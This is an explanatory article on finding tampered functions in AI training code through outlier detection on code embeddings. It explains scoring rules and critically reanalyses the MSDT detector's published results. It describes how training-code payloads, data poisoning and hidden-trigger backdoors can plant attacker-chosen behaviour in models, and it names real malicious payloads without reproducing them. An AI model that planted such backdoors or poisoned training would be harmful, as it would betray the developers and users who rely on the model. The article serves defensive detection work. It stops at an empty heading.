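# Finding Malicious Functions in AI Training Code by Outlier Analysis of Code Embeddings

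## What is a backdoor in training code, and why look for outliers?

Outlier analysis of code embeddings searches a large body of source code for functions that somebody has tampered with. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as reading a file or computing an average. A language model trained on code converts each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar functions get similar vectors. If malicious functions are few and unlike the rest, their vectors should lie far from the others, and a reviewer can read those functions first, without running the code or knowing beforehand what the attack looks like. Tsfaty and Fire (2023), in *Malicious source code detection using a translation model*, tried this on a collection of more than 600,000 functions from ordinary Python software. Direct tests on the code that trains AI models are scarce, so much of what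 can be said about that code is prediction based on work on ordinary software and the general study of anomalies.

### The parts of a training pipeline

A training pipeline is all the code that turns data into a trained model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists its steps in order: load the dataset, initialise the model, optimise it over many rounds, evaluate it from time to time, and export the result. A short script can hold nearly all of this. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a library for pretraining small language models, and its demonstration script is about a dozen lines long.

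The first of those lines load the data. They specify a tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces called tokens, open a stream of web text, and supply the text in batches of eight passages of 1,024 tokens each. Larger projects also filter, deduplicate and label their data at this stage. The next lines define the model, a 12-layer network of the GPT-2 design. For every batch, the model makes predictions, and a loss function compares them with the right answers and returns a single number, the loss, which is higher when the predictions are worse. The training code then calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters, its internal numbers, changed slightly. An optimiser (AdamW in this script, a common choice) adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The loss function does not appear in the script because the library computes the loss internally.

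The other values in the script are configuration: a learning rate of 0.0003, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, and a limit of 1,000 steps. Configuration matters because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a changed routing rule in the software that gathers data can alter the make-up of a training set without any change to the training code. Evaluation, which measures the model on data held back from training, is optional in the demonstration.

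Training code relies on dependencies, the outside packages that a program imports, which import further packages. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. The stack has 4,664 direct dependencies, pulls in 11,508 packages in total, and contains roughly 392 million lines of code. This includes software for serving finished models, so a training pipeline alone would be smaller, but still far too large for a team to read line by line.

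### Three things called a backdoor

A code-level backdoor is hidden malicious behaviour that someone has written into a program's source code. *ROSA* (2025), which presents a tool for finding backdoors in programs, traces the word to a concealed, unprotected way into a fortified castle. Security researchers usually use it to mean hidden access. In Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), *Not In My Git Yard*, the typical case is a secret input that gives its sender privileges. For example, a tampered release of the file server vsFTPd opened a remote administrator's shell to anyone who logged in with a certain smiley in the username. Training code needs a broader definition, because an attacker may care less about the computer than about the model the code produces. The payload is the malicious lines themselves, whether they form a new block or a small change to an existing function.

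In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data without changing the training code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that, for models that work with code, poisoning as little as 3 to 6% of the examples can be enough.

The word also describes a trained model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a self-driving system that recognises stop signs correctly but mistakes one with a particular sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. In symbols, the backdoored model θ\* satisfies θ\*(x) = y for an ordinary input x with correct answer y, and θ\*(x\*) = y\* for an input x\* that carries the trigger, where y\* is the attacker's answer. Accuracy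 on test data does not reveal the backdoor, because the test data contain no trigger. Older forms of data poisoning are easier to notice because they aim to make the model worse on all inputs.

Malicious source code can cause both of the others. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an altered loss computation can produce poisoned examples during training and leave a hidden trigger in the model, even when the stored dataset is clean. Poisoning a dataset, however, leaves no mark in the code, so a search of the code will not find it. Gao and colleagues add that tampering with code requires the least of an attacker, who needs no access to the data or the model, and could reach the most victims, because so many projects build on the same frameworks.

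A backdoor is also easiest for a reviewer to find in code. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts such as training scripts, whose behaviour a reader can work out, from trained models, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. Comparing a suspect model with a clean retraining doesn't help either, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different parameters, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

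### Checking code with and without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the code and observes what it does. According to Tsfaty and Fire, static analysis copes well with large collections of code but raises many false alarms, and dynamic analysis is hard to automate because someone has to get every package working and run its functions.

When those conditions are met, dynamic analysis can work very well. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily, which compares a new version of a program with the old one. It feeds the new version machine-generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of system call each input triggers. (A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file.) Lily raises an alarm when an input produces a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the same input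 did not produce in the old one. On average, it caught 90% of backdoored commits (individual recorded changes to a code base) and 83% of backdoored releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. The commit-level sample was small for backdoors, with 13 backdoored commits and 432 safe ones.

Lily relies on Kokkonis and colleagues' reasoning that any meaningful backdoor has to make system calls, because a program interacts with the outside world only through them. This premise suits file servers better than training code. A payload that only changes the arithmetic inside a loss function probably makes no unusual system calls, and its effect would show up in the finished model.

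Waiting for the finished model before looking for a fault takes a lot of computing, especially in pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch on a large dataset. Pretraining takes more resources than any other form of training. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, describes silent bugs such as a layer that the program never calls. The code runs and the loss falls somewhat, so the defect surfaces only after days of computing, if at all. *TTrace* (2025), which covers training spread over many processors, reports that programs with silent bugs can show much the same loss curves as correct ones, so watching the curves during a run may not help. It concludes that engineers should look for such bugs before the real run starts. There is little reason to expect a deliberate fault to be easier to notice than an accidental one.

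A very short run is a possible compromise. Gwardys's library applies 18 checks to a single batch of data, typically in about a second, and it detected 78% of the bugs he injected into 191 models of kinds that were new to it. But of 28 real bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, only 3 were of a kind that any check of the model before training could detect. These bugs were all accidents, so the figures are not direct evidence about attacks, but they suggest that many problems lie outside the model definition, in code that a one-batch test barely covers.

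Safety is a second reason to check code before running it. Malicious code may act the first time it runs, and Tsfaty and Fire note that this can happen during installation or testing as well as in normal use. Even loading a model can trigger it. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A reviewer who runs suspect code to test it therefore needs an isolated machine.

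Static methods avoid both problems, but many of them rely on rules or signatures that experts derived from earlier attacks, which help little in detecting new ones. Outlier detection needs no catalogue of attacks, but it does require assumptions about how malicious items relate to benign ones.

### Rare and different

There are two such assumptions, and both come from the older field of network security. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Using Clusters* (Leung and Leckie, 2005) assumes that only a small percentage of connections are malicious and that attack traffic differs statistically from normal traffic. Leung and Leckie write that detection gets worse if either assumption fails. Their example is a flood of connections meant to overwhelm a network, in which the malicious connections can be about as numerous as the normal ones.

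A compact piece of mathematics shows how separate the two are. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) models the data as a mixture, which one can write as

P = (1 − ε) · N + ε · M

where N is the distribution of normal items, M that of outliers, and ε the share of outliers, somewhere between 0 and one half. A detector should give every item a score such that, if there are n items, the εn with the highest scores (rounded up) are exactly the outliers. Rarity is in the formula, as the limit on ε. Difference is not, because M can be any distribution whatever. If M happened to equal N, malicious items would be as rare as anyone liked and no score could pick them out.

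Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, stress this distinction and give cases from real networks where each assumption failed. Attacks were not rare at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where on one arbitrarily chosen day hostile scans accounted for about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. The assumption that attacks look different fails whenever an intruder makes an attack resemble everyday traffic. They also dispute a third assumption that often accompanies the other two, that whatever is anomalous must be malicious. When researchers traced the anomalies on one university department's network in 1990, they found no attacks, and the causes included a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project.

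Outlier analysis assumes that malicious functions are rare and that they look different from other functions, but both assumptions can fail for code. If an attacker put one payload into hundreds of functions, those functions would no longer be rare and might form their own cluster. A function with a single changed symbol might still look almost exactly like its neighbours, even if it is the only one altered. Research code also contains many one-off experiments, so a function can look unusual without being malicious. For training code, rarity seems a much safer assumption than difference, since an attacker may need to alter only one function.

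### Scoring a hundred functions

A detector works on units of code represented as numbers. *Using Large-Scale Anomaly Detection on Code to Improve Kotlin Compiler* (2020), a search for unusual programs in the language Kotlin, argues for using functions as the units. Single words and lines depend too much on context to reveal much. Most functions are long enough to contain something strange and self-contained enough to represent one operation. A trained model can represent a piece of code as a vector, called its embedding.

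The detector uses the embeddings to compute an outlier score for each function, which measures how far the function lies from the functions in a reference set. The reference set can be a collection that the reviewer trusts or the code base under examination, including any malicious functions in it. The score need not be a probability. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) observes that the usual goal is only to rank items by how normal they are.

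Suppose a code base has 100 functions and 2 of them are malicious. The contamination rate, ε in the formula above, is the share of items that are malicious, here 2%. It matters most when the detector learns what is normal from the same data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that more contamination distorts the boundary around the normal items more. Experiments typically try rates from 0 to 20%. According to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), the rate is rarely known in real security work.

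Now let the detector rank all 100 functions, and say that the malicious ones land in 1st and 7th place. How good that is depends on how far down the list the reviewer reads. Three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of malicious functions that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign functions that it flags.
- Precision at k is the share of truly malicious functions among the k with the highest scores.

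| Functions flagged (k) | Malicious among them | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 of 98, or 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 4 of 98, or 4.1% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 8 of 98, or 8.2% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 18 of 98, or 18.4% | 0.1 |

The number of malicious functions in the code base limits precision at k. With only two, the 0.2 in the k = 10 row is the highest possible score. The same score at k = 5 means that the detector ranked only one of the two in its top five.

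## How does a detector score a function?

If someone slips two lines into a 20-line function that groups training examples into batches, those lines can raise the function's outlier score only if they change its embedding.

### From source text to one vector

*Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training as changing an embedding model's parameters until related inputs lie close together and unrelated ones far apart. What counts as related depends on the training task.

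Some older models start from the syntax tree, which a parser builds from the code using the language's grammar. The leaves hold names and values, and the inner nodes stand for structures such as loops and declarations. *code2vec* (2018) defines a path as the route from one leaf to another, written as a sequence of nodes with an up or down arrow between them. In the line `if x == 3: print("Hello")`, one path climbs from `x` to the node for the `if` statement and descends to `print`. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two Java methods that count how often a character occurs in a string. One uses a `for` loop and the other a `do-while` loop, so they look quite different as text, but they have paths that differ in only one node.

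The code2seq model samples 200 pairs of leaves from a function. A small neural network turns each path into a vector zᵢ, which also takes in the names at its two ends. The model then averages the k path vectors:

h = (1/k) · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

Starting from h, the model predicts the function's name one word at a time. For each word, it computes a new average that gives more weight to the paths most useful for predicting that word. Tsfaty and Fire's earlier paper on their detector MSDT, *Malicious Source Code Detection Using Transformer* (2022), used these weighted averages as embeddings, each 320 numbers long.

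Averaging dilutes a small change. If a share p of the paths touches the added lines, a plain average gives

new vector = (1 − p) · (average of the old paths) + p · (average of the added paths)

so the function moves only a fraction p of the way towards the added material. In a path model, p is larger than the share of added code, because every new leaf also forms pairs with the old ones. If 5 of a function's 50 leaves are new, 235 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 19%, include at least one new leaf. Most of those paths still have one end in the original code.

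Current embedders are mostly transformers, which read code as a sequence of tokens and compute a vector for each token based on its context. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026) sorts them into four families, from early encoders to general code-writing models adapted for search. Their vectors have grown from 768 numbers in SPT-Code (2021) to 4,096 in Code Llama.

Kryvosheieva, Sturua and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Code Embeddings from Code Generation Models*, show how developers build such a model. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model that writes code, and trained it further on matching pairs, many of which joined a comment or description to the code it belongs to. In a batch of n pairs, the loss for pair i is

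Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of description i and code j, and τ is a constant, here 0.05, that magnifies small differences. The loss falls when a description is more similar to its own code than to the other code in the batch, which held 512 pairs for the smaller of their two models. Training of this kind rewards a vector that captures what a function is for, and that need not include every line. Sun and colleagues found that models with similar search results could respond very differently to the same change in a piece of code.

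Pooling combines the token vectors into one vector. *How to get better embeddings with code pre-trained models?* (2023) compares using the vector of a special first token, the vector of a special last token, and the average over all code tokens. With averaging, two added lines supply about a tenth of the token vectors in the batching routine, though they may also change the vectors of the tokens around them. Last-token pooling suits models that process tokens from left to right, because only the last token's vector can reflect all the others.

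The evidence is mixed on whether last-token pooling or averaging is better. Last-token pooling beat averaging in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' tests on code search. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), which covers language models in general, reports that last-token embeddings get sharply worse as the input gets longer and that averages hold up better. According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), last-token pooling also favours the end of a text, and irrelevant text added there lowers performance significantly. If that also holds for code, two changes of equal size could move a function's vector by different amounts depending on their position.

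### Choosing the reference set

The batching routine's vector can only be judged unusual by comparing it with others. MSDT compares functions that share a name, so normal means whatever most programmers write under that name. Tsfaty and Fire took the 100 most common function names in a public collection of Python code, which gave them more than 3,000 versions of `get` and 102 of `prepare`. The method works best when the name implies one particular job. In their plots, the `get` functions form clusters, but the `log` functions do not. Training code has many functions called `forward`, which compute the output of a layer or a whole model. Their contents vary with the model, so they would probably behave more like `log` than like `get`.

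A reviewer can also compare a function with the rest of its repository, so that "normal" means typical of that project. The batching routine would then resemble other data-loading code. But the only function that saves files or opens a network connection would look unusual even if it were harmless, and a small project may have too few functions to establish a pattern.

Earlier versions of the same function are the narrowest reference set. Using them removes the differences between authors and between jobs, so a two-line change is easier to detect. But a legitimate rewrite stands out just as much, and a function that was malicious from its first version has no benign versions to compare against. Tsfaty and Fire expect version histories to help with functions such as `install`, which do something different in every project. However, few functions have hundreds of past versions, and some scoring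 rules need a fair number of points.

### The scoring rules

The simplest rule is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, usually shortened to kNN:

s(x) = d(x, x₍ₖ₎)

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest point to x in the reference set. A function in a sparse region has to look far to find k neighbours. Setting k above 1 guards against small groups of copies. If three malicious functions are nearly identical, each has two close neighbours, but its third is still far away.

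The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Let dₖ(o) be the distance from a point o to its own k-th neighbour. The reachability distance from x to o is max(dₖ(o), d(x, o)), which stops very small distances from dominating. The local density of x is

ρ(x) = 1 / (average reachability distance from x to its k nearest neighbours)

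and the score is

LOF(x) = (average ρ of those neighbours) / ρ(x)

A score near 1 means that the area around x is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours. A score of 3 means that its neighbours' areas are three times as dense as x's.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean μ of the reference set, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

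Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary separately and together. A deviation of a given size counts for more in directions where the data vary little. The spectral signatures method for finding poisoned training examples instead uses the direction of greatest variation. The formula requires the inverse of Σ, which does not exist when the reference set has fewer points than the vectors have coordinates. There are only 102 versions of `prepare`, and each vector has 320 coordinates, so a reviewer would first have to shorten the vectors or stabilise the matrix.

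An isolation forest needs no distances. It builds many random trees, each of which keeps splitting the data at a random value of a randomly chosen coordinate until every point is alone. Outliers tend to need fewer splits. If h(x) is the average number of splits for x, and c(n) the number to expect in a tree built from n points, the score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

which approaches 1 for points that separate almost at once and is about 0.5 for points that take the expected number of splits.

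ECOD measures how far into the tail of the data a value lies, one coordinate at a time. The left tail of x in coordinate j is the share of points with a value no greater than xⱼ, and the right tail is the share with a value no smaller. ECOD sums −ln(tail) over all coordinates three times, first with the left tails, then with the right tails, and then with the tail on the side where each coordinate's distribution has its longer tail. The score is the largest of the three sums. ECOD is fast and has no settings, but it cannot detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

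DBSCAN, the rule in MSDT, is a clustering method with two settings, min_samples and eps. A point is a core point if at least min_samples points, itself included, lie within a distance eps of it. Core points within eps of one another belong to the same cluster, as do other points within eps of a core point. All remaining points are noise. This only labels each function as noise or not, so Tsfaty and Fire rank the noise points by their distance from the border of the nearest cluster. If min_samples is 10, a function with nine or fewer recorded versions cannot form a cluster, so every version counts as noise.

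### Eight points under three rules

These rules can give different results even on a very small dataset. In the table, A, B and C form a tight triangle, and E, F and G form the same triangle at four times the size. D lies a little way from the tight group, and H lies a little way from the loose one. Both kNN and LOF use k = 2.

| Point | Coordinates | kNN distance | LOF | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
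| A | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| D | (4, 0) | 4.00 | **2.69** | 0.73 |
| E | (20, 0) | 4.00 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| F | (24, 0) | 5.66 | 0.93 | 1.76 |
| G | (20, 4) | 5.66 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| H | (26, 6) | **6.32** | 1.31 | **1.99** |

kNN ranks H as the most anomalous point and gives D the same score as E, an ordinary member of the loose triangle. LOF ranks D first by a wide margin. D's nearest neighbours are B and A, at reachability distances of 3 and 4, so its density is 1/3.5, or 0.286. The densities of B and A are 0.828 and 0.707, which average 0.768. Dividing 0.768 by 0.286 gives D an LOF score of 2.69. Mahalanobis distance also ranks H first, but it ranks D last of the eight points because D lies closest to the overall mean, in the gap between the two groups.

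The tight triangle could represent a function that everybody writes nearly the same way, and the loose one a function that everybody writes differently. D would then depart from a strong convention, while H would be an unusual version of a function that varies anyway. A reviewer looking for tampering might well want to read D first, but cannot tell from the geometry which of the two is malicious.

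DBSCAN can give either answer, depending on eps. With min_samples at 3 and eps at 2, only A, B and C form a cluster, so D and the whole loose group are noise. With eps at 6, D joins the tight cluster and H is the only noise point.

### What two benchmarks on text found

Researchers have compared these rules more thoroughly on embeddings of ordinary text than on embeddings of code. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2026) used 12 datasets of news, film reviews, phone messages, emails, research abstracts and encyclopedia entries. They treated some categories in each dataset as normal and others as anomalous, such as spam among legitimate messages. They combined 33 embeddings with ten detectors. Seven of the detectors are simple and three are deep, which means those three are neural networks. One deep detector is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct normal items, then scores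 an item by how much its reconstruction differs from the original.

Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the 12 datasets for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Type | With the best embedding for each dataset | Averaged over all embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | simple | 90.71% | 77.74% |
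| Autoencoder | deep | 89.45% | 78.88% |
| LOF | simple | 88.23% | 78.28% |
| Deep SVDD | deep | 85.03% | 70.05% |
| ECOD | simple | 80.95% | 63.10% |
| Isolation forest | simple | 80.51% | 67.96% |

Xiao and Fan conclude that results depend largely on the quality of the embedding and that deep detectors have no advantage over simple ones. The first conclusion looks solid. With GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, kNN averaged 67.64%, about 23 points below its best result, while replacing kNN with the autoencoder changed the best result by only about one point. The second conclusion depends on which figures are compared. The autoencoder leads slightly when results are averaged over all embeddings, though hardly by enough to justify its added complexity. The best-embedding figures are also optimistic for every detector, because finding the best embedding for a dataset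 requires labels and no single embedding was best on every dataset. For pooling, using the last token's vector beat averaging the token vectors in most cases.

Anomalies made up between 12% and 62.5% of the test items, far more than we would expect of malicious functions. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight embeddings and eight simple detectors, but no deep ones, on six datasets with more realistic anomaly rates of roughly 3 to 4.5%. The most robust detectors were kNN and INNE, a relative of the isolation forest that uses spheres instead of straight splits. Performance depended heavily on the task. Several combinations of embedding and detector exceeded 95% on email spam, but results rarely passed 60% on hate speech and offensive language. Spam contains odd spellings and web addresses, whereas an offensive message may differ from a harmless one only in tone.

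Scoring rules disagreed in practice on phone-message spam. On the same OpenAI embedding, ECOD reached 88% and kNN only 35%, even after Cao and colleagues had searched for good settings. A result below 50% means that kNN tended to rate spam as *more* normal than legitimate messages. Cao and colleagues observe that spam messages resemble one another and form compact clusters, so each has many close neighbours, all of them spam.

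The reference set probably explains much of this. Cao and colleagues left the spam in the data that defined normal. Xiao and Fan used the same collection of messages but compared new messages only with legitimate ones. Averaged over embeddings, kNN scored about 35% in the first study and 75% in the second. The comparison is rough because the studies used partly different embeddings, but a clean reference set seems to matter a lot when anomalies are near-copies of each other.

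These results may not hold for code. The anomalies in both benchmarks are whole texts of a different kind, such as an advertisement among personal messages, whereas a tampered function is mostly the original function. The weak results on offensive language may therefore better indicate how well detectors would find small payloads than the strong results on spam, though this prediction rests on a loose analogy.

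### Setting a threshold without labels

The detector flags a function when its score exceeds a threshold t. Cao and colleagues define t as fixed in advance, which leaves open how to choose it when nobody knows which functions are malicious. The easiest approach is to skip the threshold and review as many of the highest-scoring functions as time allows, such as the top 50.

Another way is to assume a contamination rate. If the reviewer guesses 1%, the detector flags the highest-scoring 1% of functions, even if the code base is clean. A third way is to score trusted functions that the reviewer has kept out of the reference set, and set t to, say, the value that 99% of them stay below. As long as new benign code resembles the trusted code, the false positive rate should be about 1%, which still means about 200 false alarms in a code base of 20,000 functions. None of these methods lets the reviewer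 estimate how many malicious functions the detector will catch, because that depends on how malicious functions score.

One way to choose a detector's settings is to plant known attacks and adjust the settings until the detector catches them. Tsfaty and Fire chose eps and min_samples this way, which raised the share of true attacks among the flagged functions from 73.8% to 95.3% but left recall almost unchanged, at 63.2% before and 63.7% after. Although the scoring rule itself used no labels, the choice of settings did. A value of eps that separates five particular payloads from benign code depends on how far those payloads move a function's vector, so a new payload that moves it less could fall inside a cluster. Choosing the embedding or the scoring rule by its results on known attacks has the same effect. A fairer test would tune the detector on some kinds of attack and measure it on others.

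## How well has outlier analysis found injected malicious functions?

The most direct test of this approach is the experiment behind MSDT, in which Tsfaty and Fire planted malicious code in ordinary Python functions and checked whether those functions became outliers. They were concerned with supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software that other people download and trust. In 2021, for example, attackers altered an upload script from the software company Codecov so that it sent them customers' keys and login details. Customers kept downloading the script for two months.

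### How the experiment worked

Tsfaty and Fire took the functions for their main outlier test from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of 457,461 Python functions with descriptions. They used the 48,627 implementations of the 100 most common function names, about 11% of the collection. They describe their dataset as 607,461 functions, but this number equals the 457,461 functions plus the 150,000 files in PY150, a second collection they used to train the embedding model.

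The embedding model was code2seq. On code held back from training, 64% of the words it predicted for function names were correct, and it predicted 47% of the words in the actual names. It therefore captured what functions do moderately well at best.

The malicious code came from Backstabber's Knife Collection, a catalogue of code from 174 packages that real attackers had used. Tsfaty and Fire chose five payloads that were popular and easy to insert into another function, but these carry out only two different attacks. Four are versions of one program, which steals login tokens for the chat service Discord. Two of these hide the program in an encoded string and differ only in the command that runs it. The third splits the encoded string into pieces, and the fourth contains the program as readable code, which makes it much longer. The fifth payload starts a keylogger from a separate file to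 record what the user types.

For each function name, the researchers chose up to 10% of the implementations at random and inserted the payload at the beginning of each one. A repeat of the experiment with an embedder that uses last-token pooling would need to vary the payload's position.

They then ran DBSCAN on the implementations of each name, one payload at a time. Processing all 48,627 implementations took about ten minutes on a server with eight processor cores, so the amount of computation is no obstacle to using the method.

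### High precision, but from short lists

Tsfaty and Fire first tuned DBSCAN on CodeSearchNet functions outside the 100 names. The best settings were an eps of 0.3 and a min_samples of 10. They tried no min_samples above 10, so a higher value might have done better. These settings gave the recall of 63.7% and precision of 95.3% mentioned earlier, so the detector missed more than a third of the malicious functions.

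Both figures come from the tuning data, so they are likely to be somewhat optimistic. They are also hard to reconcile with the average precision of 0.384 that Tsfaty and Fire report. Average precision scores a whole ranking from 0 to 1, usually by averaging the precision at the rank of each malicious function and counting missed ones as 0. If 95% of the flagged functions are malicious and they include 64% of all malicious functions, average precision should be well over 0.5 however the flagged functions are ranked. Tsfaty and Fire presumably used a different definition for at least one of the three figures, so the 95.3% is best treated with some caution.

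The reported results for the 100 common names include precision at k but not recall. Each cell in the table lists precision at k = 10, 20 and 30 for three of the names.

| Payload | `get` | `update` | `log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded string, run with `exec` | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.733, 0.733 | 0.4, 0.15, 0.3 |
| Encoded string, run with `os.system` | 0.889, 0.889, 0.889 | 0.7, 0.722, 0.722 | 0.4, 0.25, 0.267 |
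| Encoded string in pieces | 0.7, 0.35, 0.233 | 0.6, 0.706, 0.706 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.267 |
| Keylogger loader | 0.9, 0.909, 0.909 | 0.7, 0.75, 0.821 | 0.3, 0.25, 0.233 |
| Plain script | 0.8, 0.4, 0.267 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 |

The best result, 0.909, is for `get` with the keylogger loader. No whole number of hits out of 20 or 30 gives 0.909, but 10 out of 11 does, so the detector must have ranked only 11 functions. Similarly, 0.889 is 8 out of 9, and the 0.9 in the first row is probably 9 out of 10, with only 10 functions ranked. In all three cases, the detector flagged one benign function. The same arithmetic for `update` gives lists of 6 to 28 functions, with four or five benign ones in each.

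The detector flagged 11 of more than 3,000 versions of `get`, with only one false alarm. That is an excellent result, but the 10 hits may be a small share of the malicious versions. If 10% of the versions carried the payload, there were about 300 malicious ones, and recall was about 3%. If recall was close to the 64% from the tuning stage, there were only about 16 malicious versions, or roughly 0.5% of the total. The published figures don't show which is true, but recall on `get` can't have been high if the contamination rate was near 10%.

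Precision at k can also fall only because k grows while the number of hits stays the same. For `get` with the plain script, it drops from 0.8 at k = 10 to 0.4 at k = 20 and 0.267 at k = 30, which is 8 hits each time. With the encoded string in pieces, there are 7 hits each time. The detector may have ranked more than 20 benign functions below its last hit, or the list may have ended and Tsfaty and Fire still divided by k. Either way, a reviewer who continued past the tenth function would have found no more malicious functions.

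One row for `log` has precisions of 0.4 in the top 10, 0.15 in the top 20 and 0.3 in the top 30, which cannot all be right. They would mean 4, 3 and 9 hits, but the top 20 includes the top 10, so it cannot contain fewer hits. This may be a misprint. The other results for `log` are consistent but poor.

A random ranking has an expected precision equal to the contamination rate, which here is at most 0.1. Most of the `log` results beat that, but the plain script found only one malicious function in its top 30, which is no better than chance if the rate was near 10%. Tsfaty and Fire compared `get` with a single random ranking that had no malicious functions in its top 10. This is a weak baseline because, even with 10% contamination, ten randomly chosen functions would include no malicious ones about 35% of the time.

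The 2023 journal version keeps all of these figures from the 2022 preprint and still includes the impossible `log` row. Its introduction attributes the 0.909 to the Discord token thief, but the detailed results give it for the keylogger loader. The journal version makes clear that the tuning used functions outside the 100 names. It also makes the code and data public, whereas the preprint offered them on request.

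### Which functions and payloads were hardest

For `get` and `list`, whose versions all do much the same job, precision at k had a mean of 0.807 and a median of 0.889. The detector did badly on the more varied `run`, `main`, `configure` and `install`. A legitimate `install` function may write files to disk or connect to a remote server, which malicious code also does.

Function names with more implementations also had better results. The rank correlation between the number of implementations and the average detection rate was 0.539, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. DBSCAN's settings may explain part of this. Tsfaty and Fire used the same eps and min_samples for every name, and a name with thousands of implementations fills its part of the embedding space more densely, so fewer benign implementations lack enough neighbours.

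More surprisingly, the plain script, the longest of the five payloads, generally gave the worst results. In `update`, only one of the six functions the detector ranked was malicious. A longer payload should move a function further from others with the same name and make it easier to detect. Tsfaty and Fire suggest that the many added lines cause code2seq to misidentify what the function does. This may be true, but it doesn't explain the result, because a misidentified `get` function should look unusual among other `get` functions.

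Another possible explanation is that the malicious functions clustered together, so DBSCAN did not count them as noise. If a long script makes up most of each function that contains it, those functions have very similar vectors, and with min_samples at 10, ten of them are enough to form a cluster. With a one-line payload, the original function contributes more to the average, so the vectors are further apart.

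Some evidence for this comes from ECOD, which doesn't look for clusters and which Tsfaty and Fire ran on the same vectors. On `update` with the plain script, ECOD placed 5 malicious functions in its top 10 and 7 in its top 20, whereas DBSCAN found one in total. On `log`, ECOD had 3 hits in the top 20 and DBSCAN had one. The pattern doesn't hold for `get`, where DBSCAN had 8 hits in the top 10 and ECOD had 4. The experiment did not include planting one copy at a time, which would test the explanation directly.

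Across all names and payloads, ECOD's two highest-ranked functions tended to be malicious, but it was less precise than DBSCAN further down the ranking. For functions named `get`, its precision at 10 ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Someone with time to read only a couple of functions per name might do about as well with either.

Copies also occur in real attacks. Ohm, Kempf and colleagues note in *Towards Detection of Malicious Software Packages Through Code Reuse by Malevolent Actors* that most attack campaigns involve several packages with the same or similar malicious code. Their tool uses this by reproducing clusters of known malicious packages. In a search of a whole public repository, malicious items could therefore realistically form their own cluster.

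### A real tampered function

Tsfaty and Fire also tried MSDT on a function that a real attacker had altered so that it started a malicious file as well as multiplying numbers. They collected 48 multiplication functions for the comparison. The malicious one was not easy to pick out in a two-dimensional plot of the vectors.

DBSCAN flagged three functions, including the malicious one, so recall was 100% and precision was 33%. The other two were harmless but odd. One multiplied by adding the first number to itself in a loop, and the other looked up the answer in a table. ECOD flagged only one of the two harmless functions and missed the attack. Two widely used static analysis tools, Bandit and Snyk, found nothing when Tsfaty and Fire ran them on the original file.

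This result is useful because a reviewer would have to read only three functions instead of 48. But two false alarms among 47 benign functions is a false positive rate of about 4%, which would produce about 850 false alarms in a code base of 20,000 functions. The sample is far too small for a reliable estimate, and the single false alarm for `get` suggests that the rate varies a lot between names.

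The success is also less independent of the tests with planted payloads than it looks, because the real attack's payload started a file in the same way as one of the five planted ones. And one file is not enough to compare MSDT with Bandit and Snyk in general. Bandit uses fixed rules written by experts, so it could easily beat an outlier detector on an attack that those rules cover.

### The limits of planted attacks

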